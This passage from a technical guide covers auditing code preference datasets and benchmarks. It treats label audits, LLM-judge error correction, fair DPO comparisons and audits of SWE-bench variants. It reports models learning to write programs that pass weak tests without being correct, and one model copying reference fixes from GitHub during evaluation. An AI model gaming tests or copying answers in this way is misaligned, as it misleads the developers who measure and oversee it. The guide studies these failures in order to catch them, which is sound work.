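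For code, this suggests applying the likelihood term only to programs with stronger evidence of correctness than the original test suite provides, such as checked reference solutions or programs that also pass the augmented suite. The other pairs can still be used in the DPO comparison.

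## Checking the finished pairs and the trained model

Test results alone cannot show how many of the finished pairs are mislabeled, so a developer has to check a sample of pairs by other means, and then find out whether repairing the labels gives a better model.

### Auditing a sample of pairs

A pair audit estimates the shares of correctly ordered, reversed and tied pairs in a dataset:

1. Sort the problems into groups by the share of sampled programs that passed, and draw pairs at random from each group. Take at most one pair per problem, because pairs from one problem often share the same faulty test.
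2. Hide the labels and shuffle the two programs in each pair.
3. Judge each program as correct, wrong or undecided, using evidence that played no part in the labeling.
4. Restore the labels and count the correctly ordered, reversed and tied pairs. Count ties between correct programs separately from ties between wrong ones, and report undecided pairs too.
5. Weight each group's result by its share of the dataset.

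It is easy to forget to weight each group's result by its share of the dataset. Suppose 70% of the pairs come from easier problems, where 15% are tied, and 30% come from harder ones, where 65% are tied. Ties then make up 30% of the dataset, but drawing 100 pairs from each group and averaging the two tie rates without weighting would give an estimate of about 40%.

An input that breaks a program is the most convincing evidence that the program is wrong. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) describes Arbiter, a model trained to search for such inputs. A separate judge checks that each input is legal and compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. A legal input on which the outputs conflict can overturn even an official "accepted" verdict, but a failed search does not prove a program correct. Among 1,046 faulty submissions that had passed a competition site's standard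 tests, Arbiter broke 51%, and the best model in the comparison broke 77%. Wrong programs labeled chosen are similar, since they have also passed a test suite. If a search of this quality breaks 15% of the chosen programs, between 20% and 30% of them are probably wrong.

### How many pairs to check

For a simple random sample of n pairs and a true share s, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( s(1 − s) / n )

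With 200 pairs and a true share of 30%, the margin of error is 6.4 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes 800 pairs. Comparisons between two datasets are less precise. If a repair lowers the share of ties from 30% to 20%, two audits of 200 pairs each measure the difference to within about 8 points.

A sample of 200 pairs is large enough to estimate the share of ties but not the share of reversed pairs. In the first illustration, 0.4% of pairs were reversed at a solve rate of 20%, so a sample of 200 would contain no reversed pairs 45% of the time. Finding none would show only that the true share is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

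A language model can judge many more programs than people can, but its mistakes shift the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with the formula that gave the solve rate from the pass rate:

true share correct = (reported share − b) / (a − b)

Here a and b are the judge's own true positive and false positive rates. If a is 90%, b is 30%, and 45% of the chosen programs are correct, the judge marks 57% of them as correct. With these rates, the judge overestimates the share of correct programs when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%.

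Measuring a and b requires programs with known labels. With 100 correct and 100 wrong programs, the corrected 45% is still uncertain by about 9 points, no matter how many programs the judge labels. Checking 200 randomly drawn programs by hand gives an uncertainty of about 7 points, so a judge this weak saves no work. The wrong programs used to measure b should have passed the original suite, because a judge that spots obvious failures may miss subtle ones.

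*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports such a check well. Two people labeled 400 code repairs and agreed on 93% of them. The model judge matched their final label on 90.0%, with an interval of 86.7% to 92.7%. It accepted 24 repairs that the people had rejected and rejected 16 that they had accepted. These counts are more useful than the judge's overall agreement rate because they directly give the share of good repairs it accepted (a, 92%) and the share of bad repairs it accepted (b, 12%).

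Once the shares of correct programs among the chosen and the rejected are corrected, the chosen share minus the rejected share equals the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed pairs. Pairs in which both programs are correct count equally in both shares, so they cancel out. The difference does not give the share of ties.

### When the auditor repeats the labeler's mistakes

The margin of error covers only sampling error. Suppose 30% of the chosen programs are wrong, and two thirds of those follow a misreading that is also built into the auditing tests. Those programs pass, so the audit gives an error rate of 10%, with a margin of about 4 points. A larger sample would narrow the margin but leave the estimate near 10%.

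This is the main danger when the model that wrote the labeling tests also writes the auditing tests. Showing the auditor the program makes it worse. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, models that saw faulty code relied on it so heavily that adding the task description raised fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. With one prompting method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they still caught fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone. An auditor can safely read the program to look for an input that breaks it, as long as a trusted solution supplies the expected output.

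A panel of model judges provides fewer independent votes than it has members. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a judge overrates weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes on language-inference questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.4 on a chat dataset. The numbers may differ for code, but even a unanimous panel can't replace running a program and comparing its output with a trusted solution's.

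Even a small audit by people can find a fault that automatic checks missed. *X-Coder* (2026) describes synthetic programming tasks whose solutions and tests had already been checked against each other. People then examined 150 tasks and found wrong solutions in 12.7% and wrong expected outputs in 12.7%. Of the wrong outputs, 94% came from tests with an empty expected answer, which a simple filter can remove.

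### A fair training comparison

An audit can show that a repair improved the labels, but not that the better labels improve the model. That takes a training experiment in which little besides the labels changes:

- **Problems.** Use only problems that give a pair under both the old and the new labels, and draw both pairs from the same stored programs.
- **Number of pairs.** Use the same number for each problem in both sets. Otherwise the larger set may win because of its size.
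- **Difficulty.** Measure it once, with the most reliable tests available, and use that value for both sets. New tests change the pass rate, so a problem can appear harder without having changed.
- **Training.** Use the same starting model, loss, settings and number of steps, and choose the final checkpoint by the same rule on separate problems.
- **Seeds.** Repeat both runs with several random seeds.

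If the repair also removes problems, it helps to build a third set that keeps the old labels on the remaining problems and is topped up to the original size and difficulty, much like the matched sets in the SWE-Gym audit. Comparing this set with the original shows the effect of removing problems, and comparing it with the new labels on the same problems shows the effect of relabeling.

The number of seeds matters because the expected gains are small. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per set measure the difference only to within about 4.5 points, so they can miss a real gain of 2 points. Ten runs per set measure it to within about 1.9 points.

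Stopping training too early can also hide a gain. In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues found little difference on the development tasks between models trained on the original and audited sets up to step 40. By step 80, the model trained on the original tasks had fallen from a peak of 52.5% to 48.0%, while the one trained on audited tasks had reached 53.0%.

### Why training scores cannot decide

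Accuracy on the training pairs is the share of pairs that the model ranks in the labeled order, so a model that has memorized every label, including the reversed ones, scores 100%. Comparing this accuracy between a model trained on the old labels and one trained on the new labels is also meaningless, because each model is scored against different labels.

Scores on the training tests have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues added tests that catch wrong patches, the training reward on the affected tasks fell by about 13 points. They also regraded patches from a model that had never trained with the new tests, and its scores fell by about as much, so nearly all of the drop came from stricter grading. The reward can also rise for the wrong reason. Of the three sets without added tests, the one that excluded never-solved tasks had the highest training reward, at 60.6%, compared with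 57.8% for the audited set and 52.1% for the original. On the separate benchmarks, the model trained on it improved no more on average than the model trained on the original set.

### How a weak benchmark hides the difference

Even a separate benchmark can favor the worse model if its tests are weak. Suppose the three models below write these programs:

| Model | Correct | Wrong but passing | Benchmark score |
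|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| DPO with old labels | 52% | 16% | 68% |
| DPO with new labels | 57% | 9% | 66% |

The model trained with the old labels learned to write programs that pass tests but aren't necessarily correct, and the benchmark gives credit for such programs. The model trained with the new labels writes correct programs more often but scores 2 points lower on the benchmark.

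Programs that pass a benchmark's tests can still be wrong. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took programs written by language models that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to the competition site LeetCode. There, 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones failed.

One remedy is to grade the same programs with a stricter suite, such as EvalPlus. Another is to audit a random sample of each model's passing programs without knowing which model wrote them. If the benchmark rarely rejects correct programs, multiplying a model's benchmark score by the share of its audited programs that are correct estimates its true solve rate.

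### What audits of the SWE-bench benchmarks found

Benchmarks for repository tasks reject some correct patches and accept some incorrect ones. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks examined, mostly tests that reject correct patches, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. An additional team rechecked any problem that an engineer reported. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that a sample chosen because of failures cannot give the rate for all tasks.

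The same audit found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns per task, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Memorized fixes help both models in a before-and-after comparison, which leaves fewer tasks where better labels could make a difference. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

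In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), which led to the estimate of about 30%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both counts may be too low. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

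In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that pass existing tests. They had GPT-5 write tests for code that the reference fix affects but the existing tests do not reach. GPT-5 then wrote plausible wrong patches that passed the existing tests, along with new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, below the runner-up, which fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. The gap between them shifted by 4.6 points, more than most of the training gains that developers hope to measure.

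Some new tests also rejected correct patches. Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks whose added tests required details of the reference fix, and they corrected or removed those tests before reporting the results above. Without the new tests for these tasks, the count falls to 1,683 patches (15.2%). They describe 53 out of 500 as a false negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this counts tasks, not correct patches that the tests reject. One of their main examples is also debatable, because a new Django test requires the program to accept a non-text password, which the issue, as they summarize it, does not mention.

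### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 changed

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision released in October 2026, discarded 89 of the original 731 tasks and repaired 391, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the problems that AI-assisted audits had flagged. If a test required something missing from the instructions, the engineers added it to the instructions and kept the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to solve the revised task from its text.

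They also changed how the benchmark runs. With open internet access, one model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them after they blocked the site. Agents can now connect only to the model they run on, and each patch is graded in a fresh container, so changes that an agent makes elsewhere in its sandbox no longer affect the result.

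The revision did much less about weak tests. The engineers did not write new ones, so they discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests and repaired one by adding a single check. OpenAI's engineers had marked about 69 tasks as having this problem. On 150 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The best system now solves 99.4% of the V2 tasks, which shows that nearly all of them are solvable, but some of the passing patches may still be wrong.

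Scores from the two versions are not comparable. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) checked 80 of the original tasks and found that V2 had dropped nine. Three others had a rewritten reference fix and additional tests in V2, although Dan and colleagues say they changed no reference solution. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same version for both measurements.

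### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A gain on a basic suite vanishes on its stricter version | The model learned to write programs that merely pass | Read programs that pass only the basic suite |
| Accuracy on training pairs rises while separate scores fall | The model is memorizing wrong pairs | Compare one epoch with several, and audit the pairs with the highest early loss |
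| Training scores fall after adding tests, but separate scores stay the same | Stricter grading | Regrade the old model's programs with the new tests |
| The gain appears only on problems with tests from the same generator | The model learned that generator's habits | Use tests from an independent source |
| The audit finds few errors, but training makes the model worse | The auditor shares the labeler's mistakes, or DPO is lowering the probability of both programs | Judge a sample with trusted solutions, and track both probabilities |
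| The model writes more brute-force programs | The training tests have only small inputs | Run the chosen programs on the largest legal inputs |
| The model copies one output format or error message | The tests reject other valid answers | Look for rejected programs that all fail the same check |
| The better label set changes from seed to seed | The difference is smaller than the noise | Add seeds and benchmark problems |
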